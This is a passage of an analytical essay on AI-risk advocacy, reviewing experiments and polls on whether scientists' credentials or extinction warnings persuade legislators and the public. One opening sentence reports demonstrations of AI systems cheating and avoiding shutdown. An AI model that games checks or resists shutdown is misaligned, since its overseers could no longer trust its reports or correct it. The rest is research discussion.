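Buck and Soares disagree about why politicians have become more receptive. Buck attributes the change in Washington almost entirely to better AI. Soares replies that he was getting encouraging reactions from staffers in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place in late 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek's model caused alarm. He adds that demonstrations of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown have mattered at least as much as the systems' growing abilities. By June 2025, Abby Babby was telling advocates, in *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, that policymakers already knew AI was a big deal and now needed to hear what America should do about it.

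Legislators everywhere could read about the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so their responses offer a rough test of whether earlier briefings matter. If they do, the British Parliament should have responded more strongly than comparable legislatures that ControlAI had never visited. The comparison would be imperfect, since advocates choose where to work.

PauseAI has informally tried campaigning first on harms narrower than extinction. A commenter on Soares's post who spent about a year at the group had expected people who joined for other reasons to come to care about extinction risk, much as people who turn vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group of 80,000 people, shared PauseAI's material but got no response. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. These appeals were to the public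 rather than to legislators, and PauseAI may have run them badly, but the commenter concluded that the group should put extinction first in everything it does. When PauseAI later protested that Google DeepMind had broken its safety commitments, protesters cited extinction in their signs and speeches as a major reason to care.

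## Experiments and surveys with legislators

ControlAI can't observe how the politicians it briefed would have responded to a different briefing. A field experiment can approximate that comparison by randomly assigning different messages to a large number of legislators.

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Purdue University political scientists Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. The emails went out in late 2021 and invited the offices to a webinar that December. Each office received one of six versions at random.

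Some emails told a story, which the Schiffs call a narrative, such as the growing competition between the United States and China or the arrest of Robert Williams, an innocent man, because of faulty facial recognition. Others gave expert information, meaning neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet. The control email gave only basic background on the think tank. Each of the three kinds came in two frames, one stressing economic and technological competition and the other ethics, for six versions in all.

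The Schiffs then recorded whether offices clicked on links to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives raised it by 34%.

These are relative increases, so the absolute effects could be large or small. If 5% of offices engaged with the control email, expert information would have raised engagement to 6.4% and narratives to 6.7%, and more than nine in ten offices would still have ignored the message. If 20% engaged with the control email, the other two rates would have been about 26% and 27%.

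The study's abstract doesn't give a margin of error or the control rate, which affects how easily chance could explain the result. If the Schiffs split the offices evenly, about 2,400 received each kind of email. With a control rate of 5%, the gain from expert information would have been 1.4 percentage points, or about 34 offices, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. With a control rate of 20%, the gain would have been 5.6 percentage points with a margin of about 2.4, which would be much more convincing. In both cases, the difference between narratives and expert information would be too small to distinguish from chance, so there is no reason to think that narratives worked better.

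Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition. Offices engaged more when their legislature had more staff and resources, and when their state had less experience of AI policy. Neither the ethics frame nor the competition frame was about extinction, and the experiment predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how legislators would treat the extinction warning today.

### What the control email tested

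The control email is relevant to credential signalling because it contained little beyond who the sender was. In a London School of Economics blog article, Schiff and Schiff describe it as basic background on the organisation with a link to its website. This is somewhat like the start of a briefing, when a visitor establishes her credibility. Offices responded more often to emails that contained a story or facts than to this one. If meetings work the same way, an advocate shouldn't spend long on introductions.

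The Schiffs' experiment doesn't show whether the think tank's standing mattered, because they worked with the same organisation throughout and had no group of offices that heard from an unknown sender. The think tank's name might have doubled the response to every version or made no difference.

Part of the gap may also come from what each email offered. A staffer has more reason to click on a story about a wrongful arrest than on an organisation's website, even if she trusts the organisation completely.

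The experiment didn't vary anyone's technical training either. The "expert information" was a fact sheet about AI, which a campaigner could also have sent. To test credentials, the Schiffs would have had to send the same fact sheet from people with different training. None of the emails centered on a list of worried scientists like the one advocates hand to staffers. Such a list would give staffers information about the danger as well as about the visitor, so it might work better than a paragraph about a think tank.

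A sender can also tell a personal story without mentioning a degree. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials. In the first two, researchers emailed legislators fact sheets about substance use. Legislators clicked on the fact sheet significantly more often when the sender included his own experience of substance use or his reasons for studying it. Someone who has resigned from an AI company has a similar personal story, though clicking on a fact sheet does not mean a legislator will vote differently.

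### A scientist or a fellow politician

Climate policy offers a closer test of a scientist's credentials. For *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?* (2026), Pereira, Perez and colleagues worked with Oxford Net Zero, a University of Oxford programme, to invite 21,932 officials in the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and France to its April 2021 webinar for local politicians. They randomly varied whether the invitation came from a climate scientist or a local councillor. The scientist was a professor who had co-written a report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the councillor represented a midsize city in the professor's country. In Germany, a third group received the invitation from a German local politician instead.

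The subject line and email address were the same in every version. Officials learned who was writing only when they opened the message, so the researchers studied the 5,298 who did. (The paper gives the opening rate as 27%, but its own figures work out at 24%.)

European officials were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click on a link when the invitation came from a scientist than when it came from a fellow politician, a gap that chance would produce only about 3 times in 100. The researchers had expected politicians to respond better to a fellow politician. The difference ranged from 0.9 points in Switzerland to 5 points in Italy.

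American officials were 4.2 percentage points less likely to click when the scientist invited them, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 10-point fall to a 2-point rise. The abstract's statement that American officials "responded negatively" to climate scientists is therefore too strong. By a rough calculation, the difference between Europe and America is only just statistically significant.

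Pereira and colleagues suspect that American officials reacted differently because climate change is so politicised in the United States. If they are right, a split between the parties over AI risk, which Wasil feared, could make a scientist's title less useful to AI advocates.

The European result may also exaggerate officials' interest in climate policy. The researchers counted a click on any link in the invitation, including one to the sender's personal website, so a councillor who only wanted to know more about the professor would have counted as interested in the webinar. The researchers had hoped to measure registrations too, but most officials who registered used a different email address or had a staffer do it.

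Nineteen days after the invitation, Oxford Net Zero sent everyone the same follow-up message with a link to join a United Nations campaign for cutting emissions. Officials whom the scientist had invited were no more likely to click on it; the estimate for them was about 1 point lower, with a margin of error of about 2 points. So in Europe the scientist's credentials seem to have made officials slightly more receptive to the invitation without leading them to act. A single email is a weak intervention, as the researchers acknowledge, and a professor who spent half an hour with each official might have had a more lasting effect.

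This experiment also used only one scientist and, outside Germany, one councillor. In Germany it used two politicians, and officials showed about the same interest whichever one invited them. Officials may have been reacting to the professor's reputation or to something on the councillor's website, rather than to either person's profession. A councillor also has standing among other councillors, so we can't infer from the result how officials would have responded to a scientist compared with a campaigner.

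In a separate part of the experiment, some American and British officials received figures on local support for climate action. The figures made no clear difference on average, but American officials responded more when the figures showed stronger support. British officials didn't, perhaps because their figures covered larger areas than they represented. The American result offers some support for bringing polls to meetings, as García Martínez does, although she does so in Britain.

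### Briefings in person

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) tested face-to-face briefings, which are much closer to what advocates do. In an American state legislature, a staffer for the Veterans Caucus briefed legislators one at a time on nonpartisan, technical research about veterans' bills. Zelizer randomly chose which bills the staffer would cover, then compared legislators' support for those bills with their support for the others.

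Briefings made legislators 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill, which means publicly adding their names to it. This is also a relative increase, so a legislator who normally cosponsored 10 bills in 100 would cosponsor 16. But cosponsoring a bill is a more meaningful response than clicking on a link, and in this experiment it resulted from a conversation with someone who wasn't famous.

Most of the briefings were favourable, but the staffer criticised one bill for a drafting flaw. Legislators who heard the criticism were less likely to cosponsor that bill or vote for it. This result comes from only one bill, but it suggests they were listening to the research and not just being agreeable to a colleague.

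Information had the most effect when the person giving it was similar to the legislator, and legislators trusted groups of experts whose members differed in ideology and party. An advocate might therefore do better with a list of scientists known to disagree about politics than with a longer list of like-minded ones. The Future of Life Institute recruited both Susan Rice and Steve Bannon for its statement on superintelligence, apparently for a similar reason.

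Briefings also widened disagreement, because they convinced legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but not those who were unlikely to. We would expect this if real legislators resemble the one in the earlier Bayesian example, whose very low initial belief changed little in response to good evidence. Few legislators would think a colleague crazy for supporting a veterans' bill, so the 60% increase is a poor guide to what a briefing on extinction could achieve.

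Pereira and colleagues cite Nathan Lee's 2021 national survey of American local and state policymakers as evidence that politicians will listen to policy experts in some domains. They also cite research showing that officials favour information from members of their own party and others with similar views, so a legislator who respects expertise may still prefer experts who agree with her.

### What officials say about the danger

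Surveys can show how many officials already share advocates' concerns, but not what caused their opinions. In the most recent one, *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Of those surveyed, 93% had worked on AI policy.

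More than half of respondents thought the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was at least as high as the level they personally found acceptable. The survey was inspired by the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to decide whether to go ahead with the first atomic bomb given the odds that it would ignite the atmosphere.

We can infer less from this result about how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. The majority includes anyone who puts the risk at 1% and would accept 1%, as well as anyone who puts it at 50% and would accept 5%. The respondents also weren't a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, funded the survey. Still, most of these experienced people, whom advocates might expect to scoff, consider loss of control a serious enough possibility to worry about. They answered between 30 April and 15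 July, so news of the attack on Hugging Face can't explain their concern.

These officials may be more worried about biological weapons than many technical people are. According to Mauro, 70% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop them. Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said this was more agreement than she usually found among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. A technical credential won't help persuade officials who are already more alarmed than the technical experts.

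Officials may need technical help to see why a capability matters. In the same survey, 87% thought AI could infer sensitive information from public or commercially available sources, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* suggests that a lack of technical expertise may be part of the reason. Respondents may instead have understood the capability but considered other threats worse.

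Concern has not yet led to much action. In the survey's foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the think tank's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that practitioners have largely reached the right conclusion, but that this hasn't been enough to get their institutions to act. Of the three outcomes, these officials seem to have reached only belief.

Elected officials know less about the subject. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, municipal and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, with the largest rise among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

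ChatGPT and the pause letter both came out between the two surveys, and CAIS released its statement while the 2023 survey was under way or about to begin. Hatz and colleagues can't separate these influences, but ChatGPT, which officials could try for themselves, probably reached far more of them than any letter from scientists. The officials' pessimism may have been about harms other than extinction, since large majorities expected more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%).

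Across the two surveys, 52% of these officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Similarly, only 23% of British MPs in a YouGov poll, published as Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. People who feel ignorant might defer to either a professor or a company's lobbyist.

Congressional staffers' views on AI regulation are easier to find than their views on AI catastrophe. Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides wanted a reasonable combination of federal and state rules on AI. In April 2026, only 11% of respondents to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress, compared with 43% for online protections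 for children. A staffer who believes the extinction warning but expects every AI bill to fail has little reason to work on one.

### Whom legislators want to hear from

A follow-up survey to the Schiffs' email experiment asked state legislators whose advice on AI they valued. The results appear in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). The researchers invited 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and heard from 129 offices in 44 states. Nearly two thirds of the respondents were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

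Legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI: academics and think tanks, private companies, advocacy groups, the public, the media, the federal government and international bodies. Democrats on average ranked academics and think tanks second on AI policy in general, and Republicans ranked them third. Both parties ranked them second on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competition.

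Academics had fairly high standing with both parties, which is encouraging for advocates who cite them. But Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, so a Republican legislator might be more impressed that the head of an AI company had signed the CAIS statement than that a professor had. The category also combined academics with think tanks, so the ranking doesn't distinguish legislators who value only policy analysts from those who want to hear from computer scientists such as Bengio.

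Asked to choose between two statements, 73% of respondents agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, while the rest thought those risks wouldn't be too difficult to address. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on this. Overall, 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating immediately, but the parties differed more over how to do it. While 67% of Democrats chose formal regulation, only 38% of Republicans did. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or self-regulation by industry.

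About 2% of the legislators invited responded, so these figures may reflect the views of legislators interested in AI more than those of legislators in general. Someone who found the subject silly would probably have ignored the invitation. The answers are also nearly five years old, and Jacobson and colleagues think bipartisan agreement on AI has since become harder to reach.

They also studied how Colorado legislators handled two AI bills. In 2021 the state considered a bill on insurers' use of AI. Insurance associations and business groups opposed it, no academics testified, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later the state considered limits on facial recognition. Six academics testified, all in favour, and the bill won support from Republicans, including some who had strongly opposed the insurance bill. The academics may have helped, but that bill also faced only two opposing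 witnesses and mostly restricted public bodies rather than businesses.

Legislators can find even modest warnings about AI far-fetched. When Idaho debated software that estimates whether defendants are safe to release before trial, a representative of the state's defence lawyers called bias in such software "a theoretical potential problem". The bill's supporters then softened their warning by talking about transparency instead. This won votes, and the bill passed unanimously, but they had dropped its requirement that the software be free of bias.

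### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the technical credentials of a person warning policymakers about an AI catastrophe. Researchers have tested how citizens respond to different messengers, but citizens reading a paragraph online don't have a reputation at stake or a bill to vote on.

Pereira and colleagues offer their webinar study as a template for other causes, and a version about AI risk could improve on it by having the same person send every email. A campaigner with a doctorate in machine learning could send the same message to every office, describing herself as a machine learning researcher to half of them and as a campaigner to the rest. Both descriptions would be true, so the experiment would not deceive anyone. The description should appear beside her name, where staffers see it before deciding whether to open the email.

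The email would state the extinction warning and ask for a meeting. Accepting would show that the office was willing to hear the warning. After the meeting, the researchers could ask the staffer in a short questionnaire how likely she thought a catastrophe was, and later check whether the legislator signed a statement or cosponsored a bill. This would measure willingness to listen, belief and action separately. People who accept a meeting may be unusual, so the researchers would need to compare all the offices they had emailed when measuring action.

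The number of offices needed depends on how often they respond. The rates in this table are invented. The sample sizes give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Response to the campaigner | Response to the researcher | Offices needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | About 4,400 |
| 5% | 6.4% | About 8,600 |
| 2% | 3% | About 7,600 |
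| 1% | 2% | About 4,600 |

An experiment using America's roughly 7,300 state legislative offices could detect a rise in the response rate from 5% to 7%, but not from 5% to 6.4%, which would match the 28% relative increase from expert information in the Schiffs' experiment. Congress, with 535 members, is far too small, because the rate would have to rise from 5% to about 12% for researchers to expect to detect it. They would also need to stop colleagues from comparing different versions of the email. Pereira and colleagues sent everyone in the same local government the same version to prevent this, but that approach requires a larger sample.

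A more ambitious experiment would also vary the warning, so that some offices read about extinction and others about cyberattacks. It could test whether credentials help more when the claim sounds crazier, as advocates tend to assume. Detecting a 2-point difference in the effect of credentials between the two warnings would take about four times as many offices, or nearly 18,000. There aren't that many state legislators, but Pereira and colleagues emailed more than 18,000 local officials.

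All of this would take up officials' time. Pereira and colleagues limited this burden by using a webinar that Oxford Net Zero had already planned and by calculating the smallest sample that would answer their question. An AI experiment should likewise offer meetings that the campaigner intends to hold.

ControlAI could run a smaller experiment on cited authority during its ordinary briefings by tossing a coin before each one to decide whether to hand over the list of CAIS signatories at the start or leave it out. If half of politicians sign without the list and 65% sign with it, about 330 briefings would probably be enough to detect the difference. ControlAI says it has already briefed close to that many lawmakers.

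## Experiments and polls with the public

Researchers know more about how the public reacts to the extinction warning than about how legislators do, because they can recruit thousands of citizens online within days. There is plenty of evidence on whether people reject the warning regardless of who gives it. Only a few experiments address whether people believe some messengers and not others, and most of those were about something other than extinction.

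### Why some Americans disagreed in 2023

The CAIS statement had majority support among American adults within days of its release. Rethink Priorities estimated in June 2023 that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most sceptical, but an estimated majority of them also supported it.

Many people who agreed with the statement must have thought extinction was unlikely. The most common estimate of its probability was about 1%, far below the median, and an estimated 13% of adults would have said exactly zero. In their daily lives, 68% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all.

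That summer, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked a new sample to explain their answers, in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. About 31% disagreed with the statement, and the researchers grouped their reasons by theme. The most common, given by 36% of dissenters, was that other problems mattered more. Many named climate change, and several objected to putting AI on a level with nuclear war. Another 23% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22% said that it wasn't a threat yet; one person pointed out that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably.

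About 9% of dissenters thought people would always control AI, often because people program it. García Martínez heard the same mistake from British parliamentarians. A further 5% said AI wasn't sentient or sophisticated enough to do harm.

Only 2.9% of dissenters, about ten people, attributed the fear to science fiction. One wrote, "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies." Advocates dread this reaction, which came from about 1% of everyone surveyed. The true share may be somewhat higher, since mocking comments can be categorized under other reasons. For example, Moss and Sleegers illustrate the belief in human control with a comment about "catastrophic fairy tales without scientific basis".

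Most of the dissenters had at least considered the claim, so they were disagreeing with it rather than dismissing it. Someone who thinks nuclear war is more urgent might still support AI safety rules.

### The polls of 2026

Pollsters asked the public about the subject again in September and October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for slower development. Their results seem contradictory at first.

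Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico, starting the day after Amodei published his essay. In that survey, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

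| Poll | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, reported by The Blaze | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Politico, reported by The Blaze | A significant risk or near-certainty | 37% |
| ABC and the *Post*, reported by The Pulse of NH | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |

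The wording probably explains most of the difference. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well be very concerned without calling the risk high. Press summaries can obscure this distinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", but more than half of those people had chosen a stronger answer.

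Even the lower figures are evidence against the idea that ordinary people find the warning crazy. About one American in six told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, which is close to the claim that made reporters laugh in the White House press room in 2023. Politico also polled adults in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany and got similar answers, with more than half in each country seeing at least a moderate risk, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

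News coverage that month may have pushed these numbers up, but some of the pessimism predated it. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in its March poll.

Support for pausing AI development depends on the alternatives a poll offers. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce risks and continuing it for further benefits, 48% of Americans chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. In the other five countries, support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Presumably, some people who choose a pause over continuing would accept a slowdown instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise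 found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast.

The parties have also begun to diverge, as Akash Wasil feared they might. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. In the ABC and *Post* poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

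Conservatives as a group did not become more worried about AI over three years in which Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize and several insiders gave up well-paid jobs to speak out. This is only weak evidence that credentials don't persuade conservatives, because other influences may have offset their effect. For example, The Pulse of NH notes that President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax".

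### Believing the warning and putting it first

People can believe a warning and still care more about something else. Chapman University surveys Americans about their fears every year, and in spring 2026 AI entered the top ten for the first time. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the fear that AI would harm the political process ranked third and the fear that it would hurt the economy ranked seventh. The other AI fears Marketplace lists in the top 25 were about the environment, jobs and personal relationships.

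Other polls show the same order. In the ABC and *Post* poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, which is the danger extinction warnings usually describe.

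Critics such as the AI Now Institute say that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises three experiments in which political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits.

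The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. So fear of extinction doesn't seem to displace the public's other concerns about AI. It might displace other concerns within governments, because officials have limited time, and AI Now's complaint was partly about governments.

The tone of a warning can affect how people respond to it. In a separate experiment with about 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about existential risk raised people's sense of danger most, but a hopeful one increased support for regulation most, apparently by persuading people that regulation could work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Both messages made people more likely to look for information about AI risk and discuss it with others. More fear is probably the wrong approach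 with listeners who already think the situation is dangerous but hopeless, like some of the parliamentarians García Martínez met.

### Jobs, children and extinction

The Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, two organisations that want stronger rules for AI, asked which message would make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction is the wrong place to start. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They showed the messages to 1,063 Americans in October 2025.

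Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. Respondents therefore saw each message about three times, in different combinations. Researchers use this method because people who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks.

The jobs theme scored highest, and children also scored well. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second-last for most groups, but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds, who had been the most sceptical age group in the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll.

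Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public", which is more than this method can establish. Forced choices show only how the six themes rank against each other, not whether any of them would move people to write to their representatives. Nobody in the test signed a petition or contacted anyone. The organisations' own focus groups also gave a reason for caution about the winning theme, because people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

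Trippenbach and colleagues also offer a psychological explanation. They argue that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. On this view, most people will notice a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The Zurich experiments are some evidence against this explanation, since the catastrophic headlines raised people's fear of catastrophe.

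They advise building support around familiar harms and then pressing for measures, such as independent audits and safety testing before release, that would also help against larger ones. They point out that campaigns on air quality and wildlife eventually merged into environmental policy. But they concede that the process may stall at something like parental controls for chatbots. PauseAI's informal attempts to recruit people through narrower harms yielded little, which suggests that this risk is real.

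If the ranking is right, an advocate with one minute of a stranger's time should talk about jobs. The ranking is less relevant to a half-hour meeting, which leaves time to explain why extinction might happen.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

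The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
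|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

These percentages come from small groups. The 60% of newcomers who moved up were nine people, and the 20% of self-described experts who moved down were two, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models learn human values from human writing. Experts may also have settled views, since those in Field's reading task barely changed their minds either.

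There are several reasons to be careful with this result. The speaker and the moderator both co-wrote the paper. Attendees had chosen a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of those surveyed agreed with the CAIS statement before the talk began. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The survey asked about familiarity only after the talk, when an hour of new arguments may have led attendees to decide they had known less than they thought.

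There was also no control group, so the rise might have come partly from the arguments, from sitting among worried people, or from a sense of what the organisers hoped to hear. Harvard's Division of Science co-hosted the event, so some newcomers may have been responding to the university's name. A better test would assign half of the ticket holders at random to a talk on another subject and survey everyone again a month later. The delay matters because the advantage of a trusted source in Hovland and Weiss's experiment had vanished after four weeks.

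Still, none of the newcomers moved down, though some should have if a blunt warning put most people off. The result supports Soares's view that plain speech works on people who are willing to listen for an hour, and a staffer who agrees to a meeting is at least a little like them.

### A scientist or a journalist

None of these studies varied who gave the warning. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) varied the messenger, but its subject was AI's effect on the environment. The study randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI saves energy and two read that it consumes enormous amounts, with the message coming from either a scientist or a journalist. The fifth group read nothing.

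Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). These are the changes compared with the group that read nothing:

| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 points | +20.7 points |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 points | −30.4 points |

The content of the message made a large difference, but it hardly mattered who delivered it. The same was true for support for regulation, subsidies and most of the other outcomes. The exception was interest in AI-enabled refrigerators, which increased when the good news came from a scientist. This may well be a fluke, because Brodeur and colleagues measured about fourteen outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and the messenger never mattered, the chance of at least one such result would be about 50%.

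Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness all had about the same effect.

Hovland and Weiss found a much bigger gap in 1951, but they compared Oppenheimer with *Pravda*, which almost none of their students trusted. Most people probably find both scientists and journalists acceptable as sources. Who delivers the message may matter mainly when listeners have a reason to distrust one of the messengers.

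Both messengers also relied on scientific authority, since the journalist was reporting what scientists had found. That makes the experiment a fair analogy for the choice between sending Hinton to a meeting and sending a campaigner who quotes him. If the result carries over, the campaigner would do about as well, which is encouraging for García Martínez and her colleagues. We can't tell from this experiment how a campaigner who quoted nobody would do.

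An experiment on energy use is a poor guide to how people receive extinction warnings if credentials matter more for strange claims. Most people would accept that data centres use a lot of electricity without a professor's reassurance. A reader who thinks the extinction warning is absurd might stop reading when it comes from a stranger but continue when it comes from a Nobel laureate.

### Telling people that scientists agree

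Advocates who hand over the CAIS list rely on the number of experts as well as their eminence. Climate communication researchers have studied a similar tactic for years. According to their "gateway belief" model, people who learn that nearly all scientists agree on a claim first revise their estimate of that agreement. This makes them more inclined to believe the claim themselves, and then to worry and to support action.

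The largest test of whether telling people what experts think changes their own views covered 10,527 people in 27 countries, who read about the scientific consensus that humans are changing the climate. The message corrected their estimates of how far scientists agree by nearly half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. It moved their own beliefs about climate change by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and their worry by about a twentieth, and it had no direct effect on support for public action.

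*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applied the model to AI in two experiments. Consensus messages led people to perceive more agreement among scientists. People who perceived more agreement tended to have more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn linked to greater support for AI research and greater willingness to raise awareness. The link through hope was stronger among people who thought scientists work together effectively, and the link through beliefs was stronger among those who doubted it.

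Those messages promoted AI for good causes, so the results show that people listen to a scientific consensus about AI, but not whether they would listen to a frightening one. The chain of effects is also less certain than it sounds, because the researchers could randomly assign the messages but not how much agreement people perceived or how hopeful they felt. People who are hopeful about AI may be more likely to think that scientists agree.

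A more basic difficulty for advocates is that AI researchers don't agree about extinction the way climate scientists agree about warming. Hundreds of signatures show that many eminent people are worried, but a listener may take them to mean that nearly everyone in the field is. An accurate message would be milder. Advocates could say that more than three quarters of the AI experts in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, or that the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in the 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares used for comparison. Nobody has shown that either figure would persuade people as well as a long list of eminent signatories.

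Some people also resent being pressed to agree with a consensus, and consensus messages tend to work less well once a subject has become partisan. If liberals and conservatives keep moving further apart in their views on AI, the list of signatories may become less persuasive.

*Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes that a message about what climate scientists think may also change people's opinions of those scientists. Many of the people warning about AI helped to create it, so a reader might admire their candour or conclude that they were reckless.

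### Advocacy and trust

Scientists often worry that they will lose credibility if they recommend policies. Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, tested six statements by a climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for a specific policy. People found him about equally credible in five versions, including one in which he called for limits on power plants' carbon dioxide emissions, and less credible only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group was about the same whichever statement people read.

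So listeners may object to a particular policy more than to advocacy itself. If the same is true for AI, Bengio would risk little by asking for independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they would support even if this slowed development. He might risk more by demanding a complete halt. But listeners may judge AI researchers differently because climate scientists don't usually build what they warn about.

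How people receive AI researchers' warnings depends a lot on whether they see the researchers as scientists or as part of the industry. Only 24% of Americans have some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% have none, according to a Quinnipiac University poll. In a 2025 survey of five countries described by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42% of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

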